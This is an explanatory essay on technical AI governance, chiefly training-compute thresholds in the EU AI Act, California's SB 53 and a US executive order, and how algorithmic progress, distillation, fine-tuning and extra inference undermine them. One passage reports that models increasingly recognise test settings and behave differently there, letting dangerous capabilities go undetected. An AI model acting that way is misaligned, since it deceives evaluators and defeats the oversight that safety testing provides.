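# How Technical AI Governance Interventions Fail and How to Make Them Last

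## What technical AI governance interventions do and what they assume

Technical AI governance interventions use technical tools or measurements to detect, limit or verify the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). Some are rules that apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power. Others restrict who can buy advanced chips, build reporting functions into the chips, or require tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Governments have put a few into law, and researchers have proposed many more.

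The field takes its name from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between rules, or provide the means to enforce one. The paper sorts this work by what it acts on (data, computing power, models and algorithms, or deployment) and by what it lets people do, such as assess a system, verify a claim about it or secure it against theft. Confirming a chip's location, for example, is verification applied to computing power. The definition excludes research that only makes a model safer, as well as most of politics. Reuel and colleagues were wary of "techno-solutionism",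 the habit of relying on technical fixes for social problems, and wrote that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance.

Catastrophic risk here covers large-scale misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Misuse means that people use a model to do mass harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The threshold for a catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing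 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives no number and instead describes consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. A number is easier for a court to apply, but irreversibility better explains why people would want to act beforehand, since nobody can repair the damage afterwards.

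### How developers build a model, and how to count the work

Today's leading models are neural networks, which contain billions of numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network a huge amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training then tunes the network to follow instructions and improves particular skills, such as coding. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers can produce some of the same skills more cheaply through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

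Running the finished model is called inference. Many recent models use a lot of computation at this stage because they write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some developers keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them, and the model is then called open-weight because anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. Testers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, for example by asking it to find and exploit flaws in software.

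All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. We measure the amount of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

A simple formula estimates the compute of a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivation. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per parameter add up to 2N for the forward pass, which is all that inference needs. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations,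 or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A cluster of chips that sustained 10^19 FLOP/s would need 3.6 million seconds for this, or about six weeks. The numbers are close to those for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gives the same FLOP count.

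The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the network reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues could neglect because it was small for the models they studied. It also applies to "dense" networks, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, counts only the active parameters as N. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation, because a count of the pre-training text doesn't include it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N per token for the model to generate practice answers, another 2N for a reference model to score them (if it is the same size), and 6N to update the parameters, for a total of about 10N per practice token.

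### From a measurement to a changed action

In every intervention of this type, somebody measures something, the measurement triggers a decision, and the decision changes what someone does. Suppose a rule requires any developer who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to test it for help with biological weapons, and to withhold it if it fails. (According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that models above this threshold have top-level capabilities.) The model in the example above was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to test it. It fails, and the developer withholds it.

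Each of these steps rests on assumptions. Measuring training compute helps only if compute tracks danger and the developer counted all of it. The decision depends on the quality of the test, and someone must have the authority to enforce that decision when the result is bad. Withholding the model prevents harm only if nobody steals the weights, no competitor soon releases an equally capable model, and the danger comes from release rather than from the developer's own use.

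The assumption linking compute to danger has some support. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell smoothly as compute rose over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. But regulators care about specific abilities, such as whether a model can troubleshoot work with a pathogen. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that scaling laws do not always predict performance on particular tasks. The rule needs lower loss to bring specific dangerous skills, and that link is much less well measured than the one between compute and loss, which the rule also needs.

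### Five ways the chain breaks

A chain like this can break because the proxy goes out of date, someone evades the measure, the measure doesn't cover the danger, the measurement is misleading, or nobody acts on it. One bad outcome can involve several of these failures, but they are worth distinguishing because fixing one often does nothing for another.

A proxy is something measurable that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to address. It works only while the two move together. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a model as dangerous as the one in the example would need only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it below the threshold without anyone cheating. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reported that the correlation between pre-training compute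 and capability had already weakened, partly because developers were getting more out of inference and data generated by other models.

A developer might deliberately evade a compute threshold by arranging the work so that no run it has to report exceeds the threshold, or by doing the work where the rule does not apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such loopholes and still favours thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify systems that deserve closer scrutiny. That standard seems fair, since almost any rule can be evaded with enough effort. What matters is whether evasion is more burdensome than compliance, and for whom.

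Gaps in coverage are a different failure, in which the rule never applied to the danger. Sastry and colleagues warn of narrow models that need little compute and still have dangerous capabilities. The 2023 US executive order on AI addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Lowering the general threshold to that level would have been a poor fix, because it would also have covered a great many models of no special concern. For example, *ÜberWeb* puts Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, at 1.6 × 10^23 operations.

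Sometimes a rule covers the right model but relies on a wrong measurement. A developer may count the compute used for pre-training and forget the compute used for reinforcement learning. A model may pass a safety test because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its capabilities, or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Wrong measurement may be the most awkward of the five failures, since a falsely reassuring result gives people a reason to stop looking for problems.

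Finally, a measurement can be right and still lead to no action. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign group's critique of the California law, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing for stronger rules, so it had reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but the objection fits the text. The law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which is much weaker than requiring an inspection. Other places have similar gaps. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the rest, a developer or researcher who spots a warning sign may have no established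 office to report it to.

### Robust and resilient measures

A measure is robust if it still works acceptably when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. It is resilient if people can notice and repair a partial failure before a catastrophe. The biological-weapons rule would be more robust with a second trigger, such as a high score on a test of laboratory knowledge, which would catch a capable model however much compute its training used. It would be more resilient if developers had to report incidents and officials had to revisit the 10^25 threshold every year. Those duties would shorten the time the threshold could be wrong without anyone responding, though they wouldn't make it more accurate.

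SB 53 has provisions of this second kind. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of the models the law covers.

Resilience needs time, however. If thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous open-weight model, discovering the mistake a week later may help others prepare, but the model can't be recalled. The case for robustness is therefore strongest where harm would come quickly or could not be undone. For slower failures, a simple rule with good reporting may well work better than an elaborate one that nobody revisits.

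### Why compute became the favoured target

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and governments could in principle have targeted any of these. The most influential argument for targeting compute came from Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is unusually concentrated. They rated the alternatives as follows.

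| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Frontier training was detectable because of its scale. It took tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 leading chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Buildings like that need permits and power connections, and most are visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that these images cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

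Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a thing. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect a user, and while one person's program occupies the chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Algorithms are much harder to restrict because anyone can copy them for free once they are published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team.

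The supply chain gave governments a few places to apply pressure. By the paper's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made.

Another argument for regulating training rather than use was that training takes far more compute. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training it takes as much compute as about 45 billion such answers. A regulator therefore has a fair chance of finding the training run but very little chance of finding one person who runs a stolen copy. Sastry and colleagues expected rules on use to remain necessary, but thought they would not be enough on their own against the most severe risks.

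Regulators also had practical reasons for using training compute, which Erben and colleagues list. Developers can estimate it before they begin training, outsiders can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets, and because compute costs money, a threshold mostly burdens the richest companies. But Sastry and colleagues called training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and expected that any threshold would have to change as algorithms and hardware improved.

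## Training-compute thresholds and why they go out of date

A training-compute threshold makes a legal duty depend on an estimate of the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, all set such thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
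| Who must act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models above the line, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies developing models above the line |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents | Tell the government about training, security and test results |
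| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which the EU rule covers, would escape the Californian one.

The EU and California count roughly the same things as training compute. The AI Act's preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release, and the European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The executive order set a numerical threshold and left the Commerce Department to refine it.

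The consequences of crossing the threshold differ more. In the EU, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption of high capability. If the argument fails, the provider must deal with risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing this requirement on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). SB 53 relies mainly on publication and incident reports. The executive order required only reports to the government, but these also covered hardware. Companies had to declare any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full theoretical speed would need under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

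The order lasted less than 15 months, which was too short for its threshold to go out of date, and it ended for reasons unrelated to how well compute indicates danger. A fixed threshold that stays in force for longer becomes less accurate. Better algorithms allow some dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, while rising budgets push unremarkable models above it.

### Dangerous models below the line

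Suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of r each year. If the capability needs C FLOP today, it will drop to a threshold of T FLOP after

t = log(C/T) / log(r) years.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to achieve it falls threefold a year, the requirement reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after log(10)/log(3), or about 2.1 years. If it falls tenfold a year, it gets there in one. After that, a developer could build the same capability without crossing the threshold. A 10^26 threshold gives no grace period, because the first improvement in efficiency takes the capability below it. The EU's lower threshold therefore keeps the capability covered for longer, and how much longer depends almost entirely on how fast the requirement falls.

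| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Published estimates span this range. The best known comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months, or 2.83-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate other researchers derived from the falling price of using open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature on pre-training and also arrives at an estimate of several-fold a year, though its author doubts the specific numbers.

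Comparing finished models gives much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of capability, finds the first to reach a given level, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute. The compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because few models had the necessary data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits similar trend lines to a different index of model scores and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

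The two groups of estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Pre-training estimates leave out whatever a developer gains from later tuning or distillation. Benchmark scores include those gains, but can overstate progress if developers have tuned their models to the tests. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay made much the same argument, and thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low for a developer catching up with an existing capability. That seems the right reading for regulators, who care about what the finished model can do, not which stage of training produced the ability. The last row of the table is also a reason to distrust 60-fold as a lasting rate. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall in three years from 10^26 FLOP to less than a three-hundredth of the compute used to train the small Llama-3.2-3B.

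Some evidence also points to a slower rate, at least for small developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, pairing old recipes with new data and the reverse. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Patel and Han warned that larger models may benefit less from careful data selection. They also argued that many improvements in model design mattered because they made bigger runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show.

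*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, by extrapolation, that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If this is right, r depends on the scale of training. Progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, and a developer working far below the frontier would benefit less than the averages imply.

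### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Under ordinary scaling laws, steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss, so it would not explain this sharp acceleration.

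The curve does not show that r has risen sevenfold, because a developer can lower loss by using more compute as well as by using it better, and the curve mixes the two. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), offered the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, the steep line could flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted other reasons for caution, including the small test sample and a possible distortion from a change in how the models split text into tokens.

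The earlier, flat part of the curve may matter just as much for thresholds. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pre-training loss despite coming almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from one larger model, came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. An official who tracked only pre-training would have seen little progress during that time, even though the models people used had become much better.

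This evidence doesn't settle the value of r for 2026, but a range of three to ten seems defensible for planning. The pre-training studies support roughly threefold, and the comparisons of finished models suggest that this understates how fast others catch up. The rate could also rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Compute is also getting cheaper, with a dollar buying about 1.3 times as much each year. Combined with a threefold algorithmic gain, that makes a given capability about 15 times cheaper to train after two years, so many more developers can afford it just as the rule stops covering it.

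### Ordinary models above the line

Rising budgets cause the opposite problem, because they push more models over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 publicly released models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. When it was published in April 2025, the estimates were about 30 and 2.

They began by estimating growth in the total compute available for AI. One source put it at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record for training compute alone suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for inference, experiments and other uses.

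Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models. They assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5 and 50 percent of it. For the rest, they relied on records of 296 models from 2017 to 2023, in which each tenfold band of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 90 percent of all the training compute in the records. The program filled each size band with randomly drawn models until the compute ran out, and they repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

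| Models above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The brackets give 90 percent intervals. When Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, its intervals contained every historical count, but this test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the model to records from the same years. The database includes only notable models, which biases the medians downwards. On the other hand, the totals are cumulative and include models that the EU rules may not cover, such as those available only in China or released before the duties began.

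Second-hand counts for 2026 conflict, so it is hard to say whether the forecast for this year is on course. The closest thing to a check is an April 2026 report by the regulatory news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote there that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The median forecast implied about 32 additions over the whole year, which is the same order of magnitude.

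A regulator with enough staff could handle 165 models, but the problem is that so many of them would be unremarkable. The median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028. Officials who must process a notification for every model in between would have less time for those three. Developers of the less advanced models would also pay for tests and paperwork that lawmakers designed for the most advanced systems of 2023.

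### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker sees the relationship between compute and risk as uncertain and quick to change, so a fixed number gives false precision. Small models often outperform much larger ones. Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B, an open model released seven months earlier. The Llama model also used less than a fifth as much compute, about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon (by the 6ND formula, from 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens).

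In Kumar and Manning's summary, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would use compute thresholds only as an initial filter, to pick out potentially risky general-purpose models for further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability well enough to help regulators choose which models to examine first. The precautions a model needs should then depend on evaluations and risk assessments.

This defence is a good answer to half of Hooker's case, the part about harmless models above the threshold. A later test can clear those models, though some effort is wasted. The defence does little about dangerous models below the threshold, which get no later test because nobody has a duty to run one.

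A compute threshold can still be useful as a filter because the most expensive training runs have usually been the first to reach a new level of general capability, and cheaper copies have followed. A threshold that covers those runs gives officials a chance to discover a danger before the cheaper copies pose it too. This helps only if officials can then do something about those copies. It also depends on the first dangerous model being a large general one, and a narrow model trained on biological data might not be. On balance, Heim and Koessler better describe what a threshold is for, but Hooker's criticism applies to any law that relies on the threshold alone.

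### Revising the number, or replacing it

The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, while California's state department can only recommend changes each year. Regular changes let a regulator choose which error to accept, but no single number removes both, because they call for changes in opposite directions. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the median forecast for 2028 from 165 models to 81, and raising it to 10^27 would cut it to 27. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024 would need about 1.2 × 10^24 by the end of 2028. To keep covering it, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about an eighth of its present level.

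Another proposal ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that would cover any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run's, with the regulator updating the threshold every three months. Their median forecast was that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals ranging from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that forecast.

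A relative threshold tracks the largest training runs and ignores absolute danger. If those runs grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, a model exactly at the threshold today will be matched next year by one that is no safer but uses only a twelfth of the new threshold's compute. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether they were covered, since a competitor's run could move the threshold while their own was under way. Kumar and Manning made the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depend on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Absolute compute seems more relevant to weapons assistance, but there is a better case for a relative threshold when dangers are unfamiliar and nobody has yet learned to test for them.

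A third possibility is to measure something closer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released OpenAI's figures, proposed pre-training loss as a shared basis for safety standards. A limit on loss would not go out of date when algorithms improve, because a more efficient method shows up as a lower loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz added that scores from companies with different data and tokenisers are hard to compare. A limit on loss would also be harder for outsiders to check than a limit on compute, and would still miss much of what happens after pre-training.

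The most direct way to cover models the threshold misses is to designate them individually. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power. Designation lets the Commission keep the threshold high enough to spare ordinary models and still cover a dangerous one that falls below it. But someone has to notice that model without the notification that crossing the threshold would trigger, and officials need criteria that will stand up if the developer objects. Six studies published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025 could supply some, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on using a model's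 reach as a sign of systemic risk.

The Commission has been slow to use these powers. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but work on the systemic-risk criteria as something to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. It is unclear whether the Commission has since changed the threshold or designated any model. Lawmakers did amend the Act in 2026, and the amendments Xinhua described postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) now gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

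Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years before the article. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at that time would have needed about 6 × 10^23 by April 2026, roughly one-sixteenth of the threshold in the law.

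## Capability gained outside the counted training run

Better algorithms shrink the training run that a given capability needs, but officials can still measure the smaller run correctly. A model can also gain capability from computation that nobody adds to its total, perhaps because another company did it or because a user does it long after release. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much counted compute a developer could save in these ways.

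### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specially chosen dataset. It usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. The EU and California both count the fine-tuning a developer does to its own model, so the fine-tuning that goes uncounted is mainly done by other companies. The European Commission will generally presume that a company has made a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model.

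Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a cut-off of 15 percent for the US rules. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general. In the scaling study they used, loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they required a fall of 2 percent. Loss in that study fell with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

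or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

A catastrophe may need only one specific ability. Fine-tuning Minerva on mathematics took less than a tenth of the model's original training compute and made it much better at the subject. Another technique greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original training compute. A cut-off low enough to catch such cases would also catch many harmless ones. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. No percentage seems likely to work well, because the compute spent on fine-tuning is a poor measure of what the model has learned to do.

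### Building on earlier models

Developers can also add untrained parameters to a small trained model and then train the enlarged network. This method, called model expansion, uses 20 to 76 percent less compute than training from scratch. With a 76 percent saving, an expanded model that used just under 10^25 FLOP would match one trained from scratch with about 4.2 × 10^25. The EU's cumulative count would probably include the compute used to train the small model, but it cannot include the compute that expansion saved.

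Savings are larger in reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained systems teach a new one, which may eventually surpass them. One kickstarted system matched the performance of a system trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. A related method, reincarnation, reuses what earlier systems learned. It needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match those systems, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. Pistillo and Villalobos used a tenfold saving as a rough upper figure for reuse in general. They warned that most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings, so a regulator shouldn't treat the number as a constant.

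### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of stronger models, can save about as much compute. A team of six used it to train Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using about a tenth of the compute that went into training ChatGPT.

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this is a small part of the compute the student benefits from. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher writes 10 billion tokens of training material. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4,500 times as much. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private, and sell only a student below the threshold.

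A model's reported training cost can depend heavily on which training runs are counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for a training budget of about $6 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) pointed out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its own stronger model, R1, and that the $6 million left out the cost of training R1.

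### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the extraction of billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale of these campaigns and the use of proxies to get around the American companies' terms and regional restrictions. They also called DeepSeek's training cost figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained from American models.

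The accusation is detailed, but some of its dates conflict. The agencies alleged that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out after that period, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1, which was released in early 2025. The agencies may have been referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

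Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI during talks in Chengdu in July, a US official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). According to the US official, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

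Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The US official said Washington considered it the main reason these models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and neither offered a way to separate the causes. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could slow their rivals by guarding access to their models, but this would delay them less if distillation is one factor among several.

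A threshold can fail for either reason. The AsiaOne report describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and further trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on them. If each example were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but it can transfer selected ones, and a dangerous use may need only those. Chinese military researchers have already trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to another Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

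### More compute at inference

The last source of uncounted capability needs no further training at all. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could break the whole strategy of governing AI through training-compute thresholds. Ord offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

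effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, but its official training compute would still be a tenth of the EU's threshold.

This much inference would be expensive for a product with millions of users, and Pistillo and Villalobos thought the cost might deter developers from using inference to get around thresholds. But the cost of a single question is small. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 10,000 times the normal compute for a 1,000-token answer, it would use 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about one part in 4.5 million of its training compute. Someone who wanted help with one attack could spend heavily on a few questions, so cost is the weakest deterrent in the cases a safety rule is most meant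 to prevent.

Ord cautioned that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference brings no improvement, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which performance usually levels off. In mathematics and coding, they estimated that gains continue up to 100,000 to a million times more inference, which reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

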